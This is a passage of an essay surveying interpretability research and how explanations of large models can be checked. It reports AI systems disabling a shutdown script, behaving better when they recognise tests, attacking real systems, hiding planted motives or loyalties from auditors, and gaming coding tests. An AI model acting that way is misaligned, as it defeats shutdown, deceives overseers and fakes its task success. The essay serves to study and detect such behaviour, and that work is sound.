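Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will find a short account of how a large network works. They describe large networks as complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part displays. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule of air, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person wants an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be shrunk more than a billionfold. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model.

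They add that compression loses edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the most dangerous cases. The experiments on nested brackets support this concern, because a simplified version of the network matched the original on familiar patterns but diverged from it on new ones.

The comparison of sizes is an argument against explaining a whole network in a paragraph, but a weaker one against shorter explanations of particular abilities. The modular addition network's method could be described in four steps, even though the network had about 226,000 weights. As Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect, those steps could have replaced the network, although nobody needed to know that beforehand to find the explanation. Many of a language model's weights may store facts, but an explanation of how the model retrieves a fact doesn't have to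 list them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, and argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The modular arithmetic networks fit this view well. Freeborn's fragments would be harder to fit to it, because a network could contain a very large number of small explanations and no short one that unites them.

An earlier essay, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), makes a skeptical case based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state without working through all the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating each day, but ecologists often have no such shortcut. They may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The essay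 suggests that advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings will be similar, so only coarse predictions about them will hold in new conditions.

The essay also explains that the ideal gas law works because a vast number of separate molecular interactions average out, which makes the pressure of a gas predictable. In an ecosystem, particular local interactions can change the result. Fleisher's analogy requires a network's omitted details to average out like those of a gas. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to another. In KataGo, one local arrangement of stones was enough to overturn the program's evaluation of the whole board.

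A reader of the essay replied that coarse predictions may be the ones people need. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Studying a model's details might also reveal something simple and important, such as a calculation that checks whether the model is still in training. The reader called this last example unrealistically optimistic, but the reply is convincing within limits. Even if a network is irreducible, people can find out what it does with a single input by running it. It is harder to know what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or that would be dangerous to try in the real world.

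Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but the neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, without first explaining what each neuron does.

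### From complete accounts to particular problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), published a month before that essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more ambitious work. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

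According to the essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, it had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Amodei argued that interpretability would be useful well before it was complete, since each advance makes it easier to find problems. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools.

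The two sides are closer here than their titles suggest. Amodei's comparison to an MRI scan suits Hendrycks and Hiscott's higher-level approach quite well because, as they point out, an MRI doesn't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. The two sides disagree more about whether researchers should build such a scan for a neural network by starting from its small parts.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete explanation as still far out of reach, partly because sparse autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing. Also, when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. The team did not rule out that ambitious work could eventually succeed, but wanted to judge it by whether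 it solved practical tasks.

Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly on a set of alignment tests but had also become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations related to this awareness, then subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The team's understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

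The same case shows how a partial explanation can fail. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour. Someone who had tried only one of those could have concluded that test awareness made no difference.

Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This is good evidence for their one-sentence explanation, which predicted the effect of changing the prompt. However, the explanation covers only this experiment, not every reason a model might resist shutdown.

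Anthropic's own team has moved in a similar direction, for several reasons that Lindsey gives in the December 2026 update on the team's priorities. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and such investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

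This work is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability has almost no practical returns, although Anthropic itself judges how much the work contributes. The work also doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. In October 2026, Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main job revived hopes of a more complete explanation. *I Can See Everything* quotes OpenAI employees who thought it might be a historic moment, but also reports that interpretability researchers were much less excited. It concludes that the finding is important but doesn't mean anyone will soon solve interpretability.

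### Every input or a stated question

The remaining disagreement is about how much of a model's behaviour an explanation has to cover. Rudin thinks an explanation should be right about every decision, and Hendrycks and Hiscott object to simplified accounts because they fail on edge cases. Nanda's team and Fleisher think an explanation can be good enough if it answers a particular question. They are right for many purposes. For example, a developer who wants to know why the wolf classifier made a mistake doesn't need to understand everything else it does.

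But a question can be narrow in subject and still concern every input. "Why did the model disable the shutdown script in this test?" is about one situation, and researchers can check the answer by changing the prompt. The answer to "Would the model ever disable a shutdown script?" depends on situations that nobody has tested. In the four-input model, a reader needs only A to answer "Which input usually decides the output?", but somebody has to find the exception to answer "Is the output ever different from A?"

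Many safety questions are of this second kind. Amodei asks for a high probability of finding a model's problems rather than certainty, and that may be achievable. Experiments with planted flaws can help estimate this probability, but only if flaws that arise naturally are about as easy to find as planted ones.

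## Ways to convey more without overloading the reader

An explanation that covered every input might be far too long for anyone to take in. Researchers have tried to address this problem by dividing explanations into levels, answering one question at a time, explaining in conversation, coining new words, and having AI systems read the details and report to people.

### Layers with a stated error

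A layered explanation starts with a short account and lets the reader open any part of it for more detail. Each level is labeled with its error, so the reader knows how much the shorter account leaves out. Suppose an insurer uses a model to choose which claims to investigate, and explains the model with rules at three levels of detail. An error is a claim on which the rules and the model disagree. The numbers below are invented.

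| Level | What the reader takes in | Errors on all 10,000 claims | Errors on 2,000 claims by new customers | Errors on 8,000 claims by existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rule | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (45%) | 300 (3.8%) |
| 2 | 4 rules | 400 (4%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| 3 | 12 rules | 90 (0.9%) | 50 (2.5%) | 40 (0.5%) |

A claims handler who can accept an error rate of up to 5% needs only the single rule for existing customers, but must go to the third level for new ones. If the explanation gave only the overall error, the handler would stop at the second level, where the rules are wrong about one new customer in ten.

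Layered explanations also limit how much a reader has to consider at once. If an explanation begins with four statements and each statement expands into four more detailed ones, the third level contains 64. Someone following a single path reads only 12, four at a time. This works only if readers can understand the parts separately.

The closest measurement of such a trade-off comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One describes another model's activations in a few paragraphs, and its partner tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The score is

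share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

The descriptions recovered 60–80% of the variation. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered this score only slightly, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially. A tool could therefore offer each description at two lengths and show the score for each, although the researchers did not test whether people would use the scores well.

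An explanation's stated error also applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it, so a very low error on KataGo's ordinary games would not have applied to positions with large rings of stones.

### Answering one question

Someone who asks why a model chose one option often has another option in mind. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the two. If a program recommends swimming to a person with a sore knee, a full justification might mention cost, distance, stamina and the knee, but if the person expected it to recommend running, they only need to hear about the knee.

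In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that contrast a model's recommendation with the choice a person would probably make. The study had 628 people do a task about recommending exercise. One model chose a recommendation and another predicted what an average person would choose. A program then picked out the relevant differences, and a language model put them into words. People who saw these explanations improved their own skill at the task more than people who saw explanations of the recommendation alone, and their decisions were just as accurate.

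The alternative has to be one the reader might choose. People learned less when the explanation used a random alternative, though the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own choice first had no measurable benefit over predicting that choice, and it left them feeling less competent and less independent. The study covered only short-term effects. It also measured what people learned about exercise, so it gives no evidence that the explanations were faithful to the model.

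The format suits some superhuman moves. In the study of chess grandmasters, the question "Why move the bishop to g5 before e3?" can be answered briefly with "To provoke a weakening pawn move." But if the difference between two moves lies in a concept only the machine has, an explanation can't name a difference that people would recognize.

### Explaining in conversation

A model that can hold a conversation could find out what its user needs to know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach agentic interpretability and defines it as a multi-turn conversation in which the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model estimates what the person knows and uses that estimate to improve the person's understanding of the model.

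Their main example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept under an invented name, sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability, and answers questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines had none of this help.

Kim and colleagues propose a simulation test to measure understanding. After the conversation, the person sees new pairs of inputs and outputs and guesses the value of a concept for each pair, such as whether the model would judge the output a good answer to the input. The score is the share of guesses that match the true values. If nobody can obtain the true values, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring performance instead, for instance by whether a chess player's rating rises.

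Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach gives up some completeness to allow interaction. A conversation may never reach some important behaviours, and a deceptive model could steer it away from them. They therefore think methods that inspect a model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with the results. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behaviour.

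*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues recommend ending with a written summary that others can check, but that summary is also a short explanation.

The experiments so far have tested chat assistants that explain a separate, simpler model, and the results are mixed. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more after using a conversational assistant than a dashboard. Both groups relied on the system too much. The researchers suspect that both kinds of explanation made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

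Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model of bicycle rentals, with graphs showing how each feature affected its predictions. One group could question a chat assistant, and the other could read fixed questions and answers. Everyone then worked without this help. On average, their predictions were off by 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered about 48% of questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20%) and about 33% of questions about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). The two groups did not differ on any of these measures, but neither used the help much, and such a small study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

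A model that adapts to its listener may also become persuasive. To teach well, it has to infer what the listener believes, which examples will seem convincing and what doubts remain. If developers reward it for satisfying listeners, Herman's worry about persuasive explanations becomes more serious, because the model can fit each explanation to one person's beliefs, even without any intention to deceive.

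Models can learn to give convincing but wrong explanations even without being trained on approval. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations that an AI investigator had written after experimenting on those models. They gave the trained models' explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effect of changing a prompt. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

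Kim and colleagues' test offers some protection, since it compares the listener's predictions with the model's behaviour, regardless of how confident the listener feels. But someone other than the model should choose the test examples. Otherwise the model could choose only cases that its simplified account gets right.

### New words for machine concepts

Discussing an unfamiliar concept is slow if every mention takes a paragraph. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for human ideas that models handle badly and for machine concepts that people lack, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, then train the model on prompts that use the word, with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly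 as before when the word is absent.

In two of their experiments, the researchers taught Gemma, a small language model from Google, a new word for a human idea. In the first, Gemma never met requests for long answers of a given length unless the prompt used the new word, which often worked. In the second, Gemma had to find a number from 1 to 9 by repeated guessing. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A new word for variety raised that chance considerably.

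The third experiment tested communication from machine to human. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. In the published example, the "extremely not" request produced a refusal, which fits the researchers' observation that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

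Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked Gemma to describe its new words. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and calculated

share of the effect = (score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

In tests of seven simple properties, such as flattery and brevity, the coined words produced 92% of the effect on average. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire produced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%. Most of what the coined words did could therefore usually be put into ordinary language. One exception was a word that made Gemma say "like" very often. The word produced the full effect, but its description produced only 32%.

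Some synonyms worked for models but would make little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

A description can also pass the check without capturing the concept. The description of one word that produced incorrect answers included instructions to give random words or strings of characters. It scored 127%, meaning that it made the answers even worse than the training examples. A reader could learn how to get bad answers from this description without learning what the examples had in common.

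These experiments measured how models respond to new words, not whether people learn anything from them. A coined word also gives its reader something new to remember. In the study of alien diets, named concepts slowed people down, so a new word will probably help only those who use it often enough to treat it as a single chunk. A later paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), treats coined words mainly as a way to control models while training few parameters.

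### Leaving the reading to AI

An AI system can read far more of a network's internal data than a person can, and report what it finds. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) design statistical models for AI agents to read. They score each statistical model by whether a language model can read a written version of it and answer questions about how it behaves. A statistical model that suits an AI reader may not suit a person, as the synonym "lack" illustrates.

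Delegating to an AI system leads to a regress. The person reads the system's report, which is also a short explanation of something very large and can be incomplete, wrong or persuasive like any other. Asking another AI system to check the report produces another report with the same possible faults.

Natural language autoencoders show that the worry is justified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and that this did not improve with training. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Readers can check a description's claims against the text, but they have no such check for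 claims about what the model was "thinking".

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a text or the method behind a mathematical answer.

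Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, have similar faults. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that they invent details and give vague answers, and that there is no way to verify whether those answers are faithful. It also warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, without learning anything else about the model.

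A report can at least include an estimate of its own reliability. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked oracles to find a secret word that training had hidden in a model. When an oracle answered in free text, the best predictor of whether it was right was how often its answers agreed across 20 attempts. Tuning this measure required knowing the correct answers, though only for five secret words.

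### Checks that don't rely on the report

One way to let people check a report without having to trust it is to turn it into a prediction they can test. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model, proposes a cause, and tests it by editing the prompt. The investigator found that Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When it renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A person can understand this result without understanding Gemma's activations. A typical investigation cost $1–2.

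Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading activations helps with such predictions. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents built on models from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

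Researchers can also intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the model's activations at the line break. They then reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

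Another of their tests is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the desired answer. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers much more often.

Sometimes researchers can find independent evidence for a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, so researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. But the tool may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four such published cases and found that Claude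 Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

Researchers used the same tool before releasing Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate on some of the eleven tests and raised it on none. The rate also rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's awareness, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time.

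### Planted faults

Researchers can measure how often an AI reader misses something by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the reader finds it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed its reward model would score highly, including putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped, but an auditor that misses the fault at least 85% of the time can't show that a model is safe.

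In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model. The most effective tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%.

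Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features in the model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator saw them and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The success rates also reflect lenient scoring, because the investigator could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. A person who received such a report about a real model would have to work out which of the ten behaviours, if any, the model had.

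Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to leave something in the activations that has no source in the prompt, such as a secret word, so a tool can succeed by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which one. This may explain why tools that did well on planted faults didn't help predict the effects of edits.

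Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that those predictions are a stand-in for harder questions, because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of consulting a tool. People most need an AI reader when no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.
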